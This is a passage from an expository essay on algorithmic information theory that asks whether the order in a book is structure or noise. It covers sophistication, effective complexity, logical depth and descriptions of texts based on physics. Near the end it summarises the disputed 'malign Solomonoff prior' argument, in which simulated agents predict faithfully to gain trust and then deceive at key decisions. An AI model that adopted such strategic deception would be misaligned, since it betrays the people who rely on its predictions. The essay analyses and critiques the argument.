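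Early tests used compression software. One family of compressors gave a β of about 0.95, but Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, consider this probably too high. Dębowski prefers an estimate of about 0.8, which came from another compressor and varied little across very different languages. But that experiment tracked how the compressor improved as it processed more data, not how much a longer context helped.

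Language models allow a more direct measurement, because they can score the same passage with and without the text before it. Chen and colleagues did this with a 405-billion-parameter model and found that the difference between the scores grows as a power law over thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), both in old books and in Wikipedia. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) reports that in many sources the code length keeps falling until the context reaches at least 10,000 characters.

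In the most detailed study, *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) scored 500 historical books and 500 long scientific documents with four language models. The information shared by neighbouring blocks of text followed a power law over a thousandfold range of lengths, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for the books and 0.56 to 0.63 for the scientific documents. The shared information fell when they shuffled chunks of the earlier text but left the nearest chunk in place. They also measured how much each doubling of the context improved prediction, which should give a matching exponent. The two estimates differed by only about 0.06.

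These results support Hilberg's hypothesis better than they support Dębowski's explanation of it. Repeated facts would produce shared information, but so would a steady topic, a consistent style or a recurring turn of phrase. The language models had also already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so encoding a widely known fact would take few bits even at its first mention. The measured growth therefore comes mainly from what is particular to each document.

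*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers an explanation of why longer contexts help that doesn't appeal to any facts. On this account, a reader starts out unsure of the exact grammar behind a text, and more context slowly reduces that uncertainty. The derivation assumes that a certain quantity is very large, but the fit to real data puts it at around one for contexts of about a hundred tokens, so the match is only suggestive.

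Even the power law is disputed. Tanaka-Ishii counted repeated strings in novels and found that growth as a power of the logarithm often fits as well or better. In Margaret Pedler's novel *The Hermit of Far End*, the power law overestimated the growth for longer strings. Such growth would mean that the amount to learn from a text grows much more slowly than Dębowski's model suggests. But her measures give extra weight to common strings, and the repeated strings in that novel reach only about 60 characters, whereas Lufkin and colleagues compared blocks of tens of thousands. The two results may describe different features of the same texts.

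Lufkin and colleagues also tested computer code and formal mathematical proofs, where the benefit of doubling the context did not follow a single power law. Both contain many arbitrary names that recur often, so repeated facts alone probably don't produce the pattern found in prose. Dębowski's model also doesn't match a well-known measurement. With β at 0.8, a language model's error should fall as the −0.2 power of the amount of training text, but Dębowski acknowledges that the measured exponent was about −0.095. He adds that such measurements vary widely between studies.

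Whether a single fact counts as noise or structure doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. The prisoner's number is noise in the formal sense when it first appears, because the text so far gives no shorter way to specify it than spelling out its 20 bits. After that it is structure, because it makes later passages predictable. A short program for the whole novel would store the six digits once and refer back to them at the other forty-nine mentions. The results of a series of coin flips also have to be spelled out in full the first time, but nothing later in the record depends on them. A detail that an author mentions only once, such as the number on a passing cab, is like the coin flips unless some other text mentions the cab too.

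## Measures that separate structure from randomness

Kolmogorov complexity counts every bit of a shortest program equally, whether the bit helps to state a rule or records the result of a coin flip. It is therefore highest for sequences of coin flips, which carry no meaning. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have proposed several ways to count the structural bits separately. A measure that gave books a high score and noise a low one would support the view that the order in a book is structure.

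### Two-part descriptions

Most of these proposals divide a program into a model and a residual, or data part. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi applies this division to observations of heavenly bodies, where the model contains the laws of gravity and the data part records the measurement errors. He calls the bits in the model meaningful information and the rest accidental information.

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed using finite sets of strings as models. If S is a set that contains the string x, K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and then halts. Given the list, we can specify x by its position, which takes log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The whole description therefore takes

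K(S) + log₂ |S| bits.

This can't be appreciably less than K(x), because the two parts together amount to a program for x.

Kolmogorov's structure function shows how the length of one part depends on the length of the other:

h_x(α) = the smallest log₂ |S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the million-character book, a model of random typing takes about 100 bits and leaves 4.75 million bits of data. A table of letter frequencies might add 300 bits to the model, and by Shannon's figures it would reduce the data to 4.03 million. A table of letter pairs might take 7,000 bits and reduce the data to 3.32 million. The 300,000-bit model of English guessed at earlier would leave 1.3 million. The true structure function can't lie above these points, but it may lie far below them if better models of the same length exist.

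At first, each bit added to the model saves many bits of data. Once the total has fallen to K(x), an extra bit in the model can save only one bit of data. From there, the curve stays close to what *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) calls the sufficiency line, where the two parts add up to K(x). We can always move along this line by halving the set and adding a bit to the model to specify which half contains x. At the far end, the set contains only x, and the model is the entire description. The interesting model is the shortest one on the line, the minimal sufficient statistic, because it contains all the regularities that save bits and as little else as possible.

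### Sophistication, effective complexity and logical depth

Sophistication, which Koppel introduced in the 1980s, is the length of this shortest model. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, define it as

soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) + log₂ |S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small allowance in bits. The requirement that the program for S must halt is essential. Without it, a short program could keep listing strings of complexity up to K(x) for ever, and this one program would do as a model for any x. Vitányi proves that if the models include a universal one of this kind, every string has a sophistication of about zero.

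Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in 1996, using probability distributions as models. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition precise. If H(P) is the entropy of a distribution P, then P is a good theory of x when it meets two conditions:

- P(x) ≥ 2^(−H(P)(1+δ)), so that x is not much less probable than a typical outcome.
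- K(P) + H(P) ≤ K(x) + Δ, so that the theory and its typical data together take few bits.

The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(P) among the good theories. It is usually close to the sophistication of x, but Gell-Mann and Lloyd let a scientist impose further conditions on the theories. A physicist who thinks it important that the fine-structure constant is about 1/137 can reject every theory that leaves this value to chance, which tends to raise the effective complexity of the data.

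Charles Bennett's logical depth measures running time instead of length:

Depth_z(x) = the fewest steps in which any program at most z bits longer than the shortest one prints x.

The definition includes the allowance z because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may run much faster. Bennett reasoned that the shortest program is the most probable hypothesis about how a string arose, so its running time indicates how much computation went into the string. For example, a proof of a hard theorem should be deep even if a short program could eventually find it.

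### Scores for four strings

The table gives the scores of four strings, each a million symbols long. The scores leave out constants that depend on the reference machine, and apply when the allowances are small but sufficient.

| String | K, in bits | Sophistication, in bits | Effective complexity, in bits | Logical depth, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit repeated | a few hundred at most | no more than K | no more than K | about a million |
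| Coin flips | about a million | near 0 if the length is given | about 20 at most | about a million |
| Digits of π | a few thousand at most | no more than K | no more than K | no more than the time a near-shortest program takes |
| A book | about 3.2 million at most | unknown, but no more than K | unknown, but no more than K | unknown |

The sophistication of x is never more than K(x) plus a constant, because the set that contains only x is always an acceptable model. This theorem gives the upper bounds for the repeated digit and for π. For coin flips, the set of all strings of the same length is an acceptable model, and only the length has to be specified. Coin flips are also shallow, because a print instruction followed by the flips is close to the shortest program and runs quickly. These scores hold for almost all series of coin flips.

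The digits of π are probably deeper than the repeated digit, but this is a conjecture. A simple method computes n digits in roughly n² steps, or about a trillion steps for a million digits. Faster methods exist, and nobody has shown that computing the digits must take much longer than printing them.

The only established scores for the book are upper bounds from compression software. The book plausibly has the most structure of the four, since a good model of English seems to need hundreds of thousands of bits.

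### Why nobody can certify the book's score

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that for any sound system of axioms there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. The argument resembles the one that shows K is uncomputable, except that the program searches through proofs. If the system could prove such a statement for a very large L, a program much shorter than L bits could find the proof and print the string.

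Sophistication can't exceed K(x) by more than a constant, so a proof that a string has high sophistication would also prove that it has high complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can therefore prove that a particular string's sophistication is above a fixed limit, L. The paper reports that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. A proof that the book had 300,000 bits of structure would be far beyond that limit.

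The theorem applies to K as well, but we can still be confident that a million coin flips are incompressible because we know how coin flips behave. No similar process is known to produce sophisticated strings. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) shows that a sample from a distribution P is typical of P to within c bits with a probability of at least 1 − 2^−c, so a sample from a simple distribution almost always has a simple model. Better compression doesn't help much either, because finding a shorter program for the book lowers the total that a model has to reach. A model that seemed good enough may then no longer qualify, and the estimate of sophistication can go up or down.

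Highly sophisticated strings do exist. According to Aaronson and colleagues, the only known way to produce one is a diagonal argument, which builds a string to avoid every simple model. We can see how this works for strings of a million bits:

- Consider all sets that have a description of less than 490,000 bits and at most 2^510,000 members.
- There are fewer than 2^490,000 such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^1,000,000 strings. At least one string of a million bits is missing from all of them.
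- Let x be the first missing string. A program can find x if it knows how many such sets there are, because it can run all the short programs until it has found that many sets. This number takes at most 490,000 bits, so K(x) is not much more than 490,000.
- If x belongs to a set with a description of less than 490,000 bits, that set has more than 2^510,000 members. Picking out x would then take more bits than its shortest program, so the set is not an acceptable model.

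The sophistication of x is therefore at least 490,000 bits. Vitányi proves that some strings of n bits have a sophistication of nearly n. In his terminology, almost all the information in such a string is meaningful, although its simplest explanation is the string itself. Kolmogorov questioned whether such strings could occur in nature, and Vereshchagin and Shen call this a philosophical question.

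### What unlimited computation does to a book

The program that finds x has to run until the slowest of an enormous number of other programs finishes. Ay and colleagues prove a similar result for sophisticated strings in general. A string has an astronomically large logical depth if its effective complexity is much above the logarithm of its Kolmogorov complexity and it meets a technical condition that most strings meet.

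Suppose a near-shortest program for the book is 1.6 million bits long and finishes within a very generous time limit, such as 2^1,600,000 steps. A short program can list every string that programs of at most 1.6 million bits print within this limit, by running each of them for that many steps. This set of strings has fewer than 2^1,600,001 members, so picking out the book takes about 1.6 million bits, and the two-part description is only slightly longer than the shortest one. The set is therefore an acceptable model of the book, given a modest allowance for extra length. Describing the set might take a few hundred bits in total, including about 21 for the number 1.6 million and the rest for the time-limit rule and a fixed piece of code.

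The 300,000 bits that describe English are now in the data part, which the theory treats as random. The book can have a high effective complexity only if every near-shortest program for it runs longer than this time limit and every other limit that a short program can compute.

The same argument applies to the measured orbit. If the program containing the law of motion runs in a reasonable time, the law moves into the data part, along with the noisy digits. A low score for the book therefore doesn't show that texts have less structure than physics.

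Aaronson and colleagues make a related argument about the outputs of short probabilistic programs. As a model of an output, they use the set of all outputs that are about as probable. Describing this set takes little more information than describing the program, and the actual output is almost certainly a typical member. They conclude that sophistication never becomes large for physical systems with simple starting states and simple random laws, however intricate the systems look.

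The usual response is to restrict the acceptable models. Aaronson and colleagues suggest limiting the computation available both for listing the set and for picking out the string, and Finzi and colleagues do something similar with a measure called epiplexity. Vereshchagin and Shen survey attempts to allow only certain families of sets, which can exclude artificial models like the time-limited one. Such restrictions can keep grammar in the model, but they make the score depend on the restriction chosen.

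### How much the allowances matter

The book's score also depends on how much longer than K(x) a description may be. According to *m-sophistication* (2010), sophistication is unstable when this allowance, c, changes. Aaronson and colleagues report that a slight increase in c can reduce the sophistication of some n-bit strings from nearly n to a constant. Effective complexity depends similarly on its allowance, Δ, and every string is simple if Δ is large enough. If the book's shortest program has 1.6 million bits and random typing takes 4.75 million, an allowance of about 3.2 million bits makes random typing an acceptable theory of the book.

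Coarse sophistication reduces this problem by adding the allowance to the score and taking the smallest value of c + soph_c(x). A large allowance then helps only if it shortens the model by more than its own size. Antunes and Fortnow proved that this measure, which is based on the length of a model, differs by at most a multiple of log n from a version of logical depth, which is based on the time needed to compute x. Their version converts that time into the length of the shortest program that runs for at least as many steps and then halts.

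Another problem with ordinary logical depth is that complicated patterns don't always take long to compute. Aaronson and colleagues mention Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules about neighbouring cells quickly produce intricate behaviour. Running time therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a pattern has visible structure.

### Coffee and cream

Coffee and cream start as two plain layers and end as a uniform mixture, but in between they can form elaborate tendrils. Entropy increases throughout, while the visible structure seems to appear and then vanish. Aaronson recounts in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the physicist Sean Carroll asked at a conference why complexity rises and falls in this way. Aaronson and Carroll worked with Lauren Ouellette to try to measure the effect in a simulation.

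The cup was a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swapped one pair of neighbouring cells with different contents. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moved one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles could share a cell.

They knew no efficient way to estimate sophistication, so they measured "apparent complexity", the complexity of a blurred picture of the cup. They replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it, rounded the averages to three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream), and compressed the result with gzip. They used the compressed size of the original grid to estimate entropy.

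In both the interacting and non-interacting cups, the entropy estimate rose steadily, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. But the researchers had also proved that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex. The expected amount of cream at any point in that cup depends only on its row and the time elapsed. With large enough squares, the actual averages stay close to the expected ones, so the blurred picture takes few bits to describe. Some of the measured complexity therefore had to come from rounding, because small fluctuations changed the level to which averages near a boundary were rounded. The researchers repeated the measurement with seven levels, and if a cell was within one level of the most common level in its row, they set it to that level. This flattened the complexity curve for the non-interacting cup but left a peak for the interacting one.

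Aaronson reports in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, that Brent Werness found a serious error a few days after the paper went online. A 2009 theorem of Liggett's implies that the interacting cup never becomes complex either, and the peak was likely due to rounding errors that the correction had missed. Aaronson still defends the general idea and the measure, but says the cup was a bad example. He suggests trying a tendril of cream whose tip wanders at random and leaves a trail.

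The failed experiment shows how easily a practical measure can count a side effect of the measurement as structure. Blurring a picture also requires someone to decide which details to discard. In a cup of coffee, nearby cells affect one another, so averaging over small areas is reasonable. The equivalent for a novel is less clear, because a single word can change the ending.

### Do these measures capture meaning?

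Vitányi calls the bits that describe regularities "meaningful information". In one of his examples, a string repeats a two-digit pattern 13 times. The model contains the pattern, and the number 13 belongs to the data part. A good model of novels would contain grammar, the conventions of the genre and the rule that a prisoner's number doesn't change. The data part would contain each prisoner's number, the murderer's name and the misprints. Two detective novels could therefore have the same model and the same sophistication but tell different stories.

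We can also compare the book with a meaningless text made by shuffling its words, which keeps the frequencies of letters and words but destroys the grammar and plot. If we consider only ordinary statistical models, the shuffled text has a shorter model and a longer data part than the original, so these measures can distinguish the two.

To match more of the book's regularities, we could choose another member of its model S at random. If S described only grammar and common phrases, the result would be fluent nonsense, but S would then be a poor model of the book because it would miss the regularities in the plot. If S also described those, a random member might read like a coherent novel, even though nobody had written it to convey anything. It would have the same model as the real book and a data part of the same length.

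If the models are unrestricted, a string can nearly match the book's complexity, sophistication and effective complexity without resembling English. If a near-shortest program for the book has 1.6 million bits and runs in a reasonable time, all three values are close to those of 1.6 million coin flips. The measures then don't distinguish the book from this shorter random string, even though the book compresses to about a third of the length that random typing needs and the coin flips don't compress at all.

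Rewriting the book in a simple substitution cipher makes it look like gibberish to anyone who hasn't worked out the key, but changes its complexity by at most about 93 bits plus the length of a short piece of code. The 93 bits specify which of the 27! possible rearrangements of the 27 symbols the cipher uses. What a text means to a reader depends on what the reader already knows, and the unrestricted definitions don't take that into account.

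A person can add a judgement about which features of the data matter. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* describes several adequate models of a single picture, including one that captures the image and the intended colours of its patches and another that captures only the image. Vitányi also considers distortion functions, which measure how far a model fails to represent the data, and observes that choosing one means choosing which aspects of the data are relevant. For sound, the function might give little weight to frequencies that people can't hear. For a novel, it might ignore misprints but penalise a change in the murderer's identity. Such a function could separate the story from accidental details, but its designer would already have to know what the story was.

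## Whether simple physical laws make texts simple

The programs considered so far treat a book as a sequence of letters. A book is also a physical object, such as ink on paper or electric charges on a memory chip, and physical processes produced it. Another program for the same text could therefore simulate the laws of physics from the beginning of the universe, go to the location of a copy of the book, and print its letters. This program would take very long to run, but a universal prior ignores running time. If the laws and the initial state are simple, every book might seem simple too.

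### How a part can be more complex than the whole

A program of about a hundred bits can print every possible text of a million characters, typed on 27 keys, by counting through the combinations in order. A program that prints only one of these texts needs something that picks it out, such as its position in the order. There are 27^1,000,000 positions, so writing one down typically takes about 4.75 million bits, as many as the text itself. The full set includes every novel that anyone could write at this length, but the short program that prints the set doesn't make any of those novels simpler.

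Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, describes an even more inclusive string, made by writing the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). It contains every finite string, including a complete digital record of the observable universe if such a record is finite. But the record's position in the list is the record itself, read as a binary number, so nobody can look it up without already having it.

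Fractals give a similar result. In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996), the physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape in the plane of complex numbers. A point c belongs to the set if z doesn't grow without limit when we start from z = 0 and repeatedly replace z with z² + c. This rule fits into a short program, so a picture of the whole set has low complexity. A program that draws only a tiny piece also needs the piece's coordinates. To enlarge a region by a factor of 10^1,000, it needs about a thousand decimal digits for each of two coordinates, or about 6,600 bits in total, unless the region has a shorter description.

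Tegmark also gives a physical example, quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). A few equations specify the set of all perfect-fluid solutions to Einstein's theory of gravity, but specifying a typical single solution takes a vast amount of initial data. Tegmark concludes that many universes together can be simpler than one of them, though *The Beginning and the End* criticises this use of the argument. Even if there are no other universes, a book is a small part of this one, so it can be more complex than the whole.

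### The pointer inequality

A pointer is the bits that pick out one item from the larger output of a program. For a book in a simulated world, the pointer has to give a place and a time, along with a procedure for turning matter into letters. The laws, the initial state and the pointer together make a program for the book, so

K(book) ≤ K(laws and initial state) + length of the pointer + c,

where c is the length of the fixed code that joins the parts. Rearranging gives

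length of the pointer ≥ K(book) − K(laws and initial state) − c.

If the book's complexity is 1.6 million bits and the laws and initial state take 160,000, the pointer needs at least about 1.44 million. The physics can be simple and the pointer short only if the book is simple too. Compression software can't determine whether it is, because it gives only an upper bound on K(book).

### How many bits the known laws take

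The Standard Model is the theory of all known particles and forces other than gravity. In *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*, Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh estimated how much information in the theory remains unexplained. They counted a constant k with measurement uncertainty Δk as log₂(k/Δk) bits, so a constant known to one part in a thousand adds about ten bits. They added a few more bits for constants that are surprisingly large or small.

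The masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives took 53 to 55 bits because physicists had measured them so precisely. The six quark masses took only 22 to 24. All the constants together took 143 to 155 bits. Discrete features, such as the number of dimensions and the types of particles, added 115 bits, or 21 under four assumptions about the particles. The overall estimate was around 200 bits, and gravity added about ten.

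This count leaves out the mathematics of quantum field theory. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the theory to a layman would require "a huge amount of information". A reference machine has no more physics built in than a layman has learned, so a program for it has to include that information. The count also rises whenever someone measures a constant more precisely, and it depends on which alternative theories one includes.

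Hutter estimated the length of a complete program for simulating known physics. He allowed one page for the equations of the Standard Model and gravity with their constants, one for the meaning of the symbols, and one for basic mathematics. Turning these three pages into a working simulation might take about ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He conjectured that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long. But he called the figures a rule-of-thumb guess and warned that the axioms are probably inconsistent and that it isn't clear how to turn them into a simulation. Figures in online discussions range from 500 bits, which one participant called a guess, to about a megabyte, the size of existing software for solving such equations numerically.

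All these estimates are for incomplete theories. Physicists have no accepted theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify the initial state. Even a complete theory would give only an upper bound. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) points out that the most concise theory of everything is uncomputable, for the same reason that K is.

### If chance plays no part

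Suppose that the history of the universe follows deterministically from its laws and a simple initial state, which together take 160,000 bits to specify. The Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, is the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space to fail. The observable universe is about 5 × 10^61 Planck lengths across, so each of three spatial coordinates takes about 205 bits. Its age is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times, so a time coordinate takes another 203 bits. A place and a time therefore take a little over 800 bits even at this resolution. Finding a book requires much less precision, and giving its place to the nearest millimetre and its time to the nearest second takes about 360 bits.

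Hutter suggests numbering things instead of giving coordinates. If we sort all the stars that have ever existed by date of formation, the Sun's number takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes another 33. But a program that numbers stars and people must be able to recognise them.

Recognition probably also takes up most of the code needed to read a book. The program has to tell ink from paper in a raw description of particles, follow the lines of print, turn the pages and match shapes to letters. If we guess that this takes 100,000 bits, the whole program comes to about 261,000 bits, compared with 1.6 million for the earlier program built around a model of English. The physics program would then make the book about 10^400,000 times as probable as the earlier program does.

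Each further book would take even fewer bits, because it needs only a new location. A thousand books in the same format would take about 1.1 million bits altogether, less than a single book takes with the model of English.

However, this would make nearly everything simple. In a deterministic world, how a tossed coin lands also follows from the initial state. A written record of four million coin flips would have a program about as short as the book's, and so would an astronomer's record with all its measurement errors. The book would be simple because it exists in a simple world, whether or not it means anything.

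This is consistent with the theorem that almost all strings are incompressible. With a fixed reading procedure and an 820-bit location, the program can produce at most 2^820 texts, out of 2^4,000,000 possible strings of four million bits. Almost none of those strings are ever written down. But this does mean that our confidence that real coin flips are incompressible depends on the physical assumption that the flips involve some real chance.

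### If chance or quantum branches carry information

If the laws give only probabilities, the same place and time may hold different books, or no book, in different possible histories. To specify the text, the program then needs information about which events took place as well as a location.

A program that produces a book by simulating physics needs extra bits to select the outcomes that lead to its text. Many histories lead to the same words, so the program doesn't have to specify every collision between atoms. The number of extra bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total probability of all the histories in which the reading procedure finds this exact text. If K(book) is 1.6 million bits, the inequality implies that at least 1.34 million are needed for these outcomes, since everything else takes about 261,000. Simulating physics therefore doesn't shorten the description of a single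 book. The total may well be far above 1.6 million bits, because the outcomes also have to produce the Earth, a species that writes, and the English language.

Tegmark considers Hugh Everett's version of quantum mechanics, in which all the possible outcomes of a measurement occur in different branches of one wavefunction, which evolves deterministically. Tegmark suggests that the wavefunction was simple shortly after the Big Bang and that gravity then amplified tiny quantum fluctuations into large differences. It would now include branches in which the Earth formed in one place and others in which it formed a metre further north. A short program could compute the whole wavefunction, but describing what we see in a single branch would take an enormous amount of information.

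In one of Tegmark's examples, a physicist called Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms and records the results as a series of 0s and 1s. In Everett's deterministic theory, every possible series occurs in some branch of the wavefunction, so specifying her report of a million measurements usually takes about a million bits, as it would if the results were due to chance. A branch plays the same role as a position in the library of all possible texts. A book is part of what observers perceive in one branch, and *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a critique of Tegmark's proposal, asks whether physics deals only with information of this kind or with the information in the whole wavefunction.

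A complicated initial state can supply the missing bits even if the laws are deterministic. In a chaotic system, microscopic differences at the start grow into visible ones, so details of the early universe could affect which words an author chose. The program would then have to store those details.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber prefers the first possibility, a history without true randomness. He describes a universe in which each state depends on the previous one and on noise. If a short pseudorandom generator (a deterministic program whose output looks random) produces the noise, the entire history has a short description. He argues that nothing in quantum physics rules this out, and that a particular history is extremely improbable if truly random events helped determine it.

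He is right that any particular random history is improbable, but this doesn't make random histories improbable as a group, just as noisy strings are likely as a group even though each one is unlikely. Suppose adding the generator makes the laws 1,000 bits longer. The universal prior then initially favours the laws with real chance by 2^1,000 to one. If the generator is correct, it predicts every fifty-fifty event with certainty, so the two theories become equally probable after 1,000 such events. Nobody has found the generator, and Hutter notes that anyone who did could immediately predict quantum events that now look random.

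### Why a theory has to include the observer's location

Hutter argues that physicists must count the observer's location as part of a theory when they compare theories by length, though they don't normally do so. Otherwise, the preferred theory would be a tiny program that prints all binary numbers, because its output contains our universe. Schmidhuber proposed a program that runs every computable universe side by side, and its output also contains ours. Neither program predicts anything until we know where we are in its output.

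Hutter therefore divides a complete theory into two programs. One, q, generates a universe, and the other, s, extracts what a particular observer sees in it. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, we should choose the one with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s).

For the string of binary numbers, s has to contain a record of the whole universe, so the total is gigantic. For Schmidhuber's collection of universes, s has to contain the program for our own, so the total is slightly longer than that of an ordinary theory. Hutter's *Observer localization in multiverse theories* claims that including the observer's location is "necessary and sufficient" to avoid theories that contain everything and predict nothing.

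Hutter applies the rule to the dispute over whether the planets circle the Earth or the Sun. The Sun-centred model has to convert its orbits into positions as seen from the Earth, which makes s longer. If both models were perfectly accurate, the Sun-centred one would be preferable only if its simpler orbits saved more bits than this conversion took. In fact it is also more accurate, and every position a model gets wrong takes extra bits to correct.

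For theories that give only probabilities, Hutter adds a third term:

Length(Q) + Length(S) − log₂ P(observations).

Q and S are the probabilistic versions of q and s, and P is the probability of what the observer saw, given Q and S. For a book, the Q term corresponds to the laws, the S term to the pointer's location and reading procedure, and the P term to the chance outcomes.

Hutter also gives a reason to expect simple laws. Suppose every program of up to L bits is equally likely to have generated our universe. If the shortest program that fits our observations has l bits, we can follow it with any of about 2^(L−l) strings of unread bits without changing its output. Short laws therefore account for far more programs than long ones. The argument assumes that we live in a randomly chosen computable universe, which we cannot check.

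### A growing library

In Hutter's theory, the observations are everything an observer has ever seen, including every book. There is little reason to simulate a universe to reproduce a single novel, but there may be more reason to do so for a large library, because its books share a history.

Let the program built around a language model use B bits for the model and r bits for each book. Let the physics program use A bits for the laws, initial state and reading procedure, and H bits for the chance outcomes behind everything the books have in common, such as the Earth, the English language and the events of public history. It also uses s bits per book for the location and for any outcomes that affect only that book. For N books, the totals are

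language model: B + rN

physics: A + H + sN.

If s is less than r, the physics program is shorter once

N > (A + H − B)/(r − s).

The table uses the earlier figures of 300,000 bits for B, 1.3 million for r and 260,000 for A. It also assumes that H is 10 billion bits, a number chosen only for illustration.

| What each book adds to the physics program | s, in bits | Books needed before physics wins |
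|---|---|---|
| A location only | 820 | about 7,700 |
| A location and many chance details | 1,000,000 | about 33,000 |
| As much as in the language model | 1,300,000 | physics never wins |

The comparison favors the physics program because it keeps the language model fixed. With a large enough library, a richer language model would store many of the shared facts itself, which would bring r closer to s. The physics program would then be shorter only if the laws and shared outcomes took fewer bits than a direct list of their consequences.

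Simple physical laws plausibly shorten the description of facts that follow from them, such as the dates of eclipses or the properties of chemicals, because a few equations can replace a long list. They less plausibly shorten the description of the names of kings. If chance settled a name, a program that simulates physics has to specify the outcome, just as a language model has to store the name. A third program could combine a model of English with the equations for eclipses, without simulating the early universe. It might describe any library of realistic size in fewer bits than either of the others.

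### Agents who choose a simple location

Some locations take far fewer bits to specify than the arbitrary ones considered so far. With the world and the reading procedure fixed, a text at a location with a 50-bit description gets 2^770 times as much weight as a text at a location that takes all 820 bits.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that intelligent beings in a simple simulated world could deliberately exploit this. Mark Xu set the argument out in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" refers to the possibility that such beings could manipulate anyone who relied on the prior's predictions. The argument runs as follows:

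- Short programs can run simple worlds for an immense time, and some of those worlds may produce beings with goals. Xu's candidate is Conway's Game of Life. He guesses at about 6 bytes for its rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. His overall range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
- The beings discover the laws of their world and realise that a universal prior gives weight to the program running it. They work out the simplest ways of reading data from their world and take control of the places where this would happen.
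- They simulate other worlds in which someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and write out the data that this person has seen. Their program predicts the data correctly and so keeps its weight.
- When the decision comes, they write a false continuation that serves their own goals.

The alternative to the beings' program is one that runs the laws of our world and reads out the data from a particular camera or keyboard, which requires a long pointer to locate that device. The beings' program doesn't contain this pointer, but they still have to choose our data from everything they could imitate, and a less probable choice lowers their program's weight just as a longer pointer lowers the other's. They also have to pick out our laws, so many of the same bits count against both programs.

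Xu argues that the beings would choose more efficiently than a neutral pointer does. They could ignore users whose reference machine gives the beings' own world little weight, which might leave between one in a million and one in a billion users and save 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, they save another 10. A gain of 30 to 40 bits is a factor of at least a billion, but the uncertainty about the other terms, some of which run to hundreds of thousands of bits, can easily be larger.

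Xu also guesses that the data leading up to such a decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so that only programs at least that long would still be candidates. Programs of that length could easily include a description of the beings' world. But a short program is also a candidate if it reproduces the data, and if history is deterministic, the honest program might take only about 33 kilobytes.

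The beings could make a novel simple in the same way. If a deterministic world with a 1,000-byte description contained a copy of the novel in an easily read form at an easily specified place, the novel might have a program of about 10,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^10,000 programs shorter than that, so only a tiny fraction of possible texts could have programs that short.

Xu answers several objections. One is that the simplest places to read may be out of reach, for example because the reading begins before life has evolved. Xu replies, following Christiano, that the honest program can't use the simplest reading either, and that even a very late starting time can have a short description. Another objection is that simulating other worlds might take resources the beings would rather use for something else, but the same work could serve many targets. A third is that a predictor that later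 turns false might need extra code. Xu replies that the deception follows from the beings' goals and so needs no additional instruction. Finally, groups with opposing goals might cancel one another out, but the group with the simplest world could still dominate, or different groups could care about different decisions.

A harder objection to answer is that some reference machines keep their working memory separate from their output, so nothing that happens in the simulated world reveals which parts of it the machine prints. For every machine that prints a 1 in a given situation, there may also be an equally simple one that prints a 0. The beings would then not know which region to control or what to write there. Xu assumes that reporting a cell's value directly is simpler than reporting its opposite, which is true on some reference machines but not all.

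LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists posts from 2018 to 2025 on the question, which remains disputed. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes the argument more seriously than he did before, because Solomonoff induction doesn't expect the predictor to be a computer inside the world it predicts, but he still has many reservations. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that nobody has turned the argument into a formal proof, and guessed that an attempt would fail.

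The bounds on prediction error apply even if the argument is right. If the honest program is deterministic and 261,000 bits long, the probabilities that the prior gives to wrong symbols add up to at most about 180,000 over all predictions, however many worlds contain scheming inhabitants. But those inhabitants could predict faithfully for years and save their errors for the few decisions they wanted to influence.

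## How the answer depends on the machine and on background knowledge

The totals so far, from 5,300 bits for the ideal orbit to 1.6 million for the book, assume a reference machine like an ordinary computer. The same strings have different totals on another machine, and someone who already owns a book needs only its title to find it. Whether a text counts as noise might therefore depend on the machine used and on what the person measuring it already has.

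### What the invariance theorem allows

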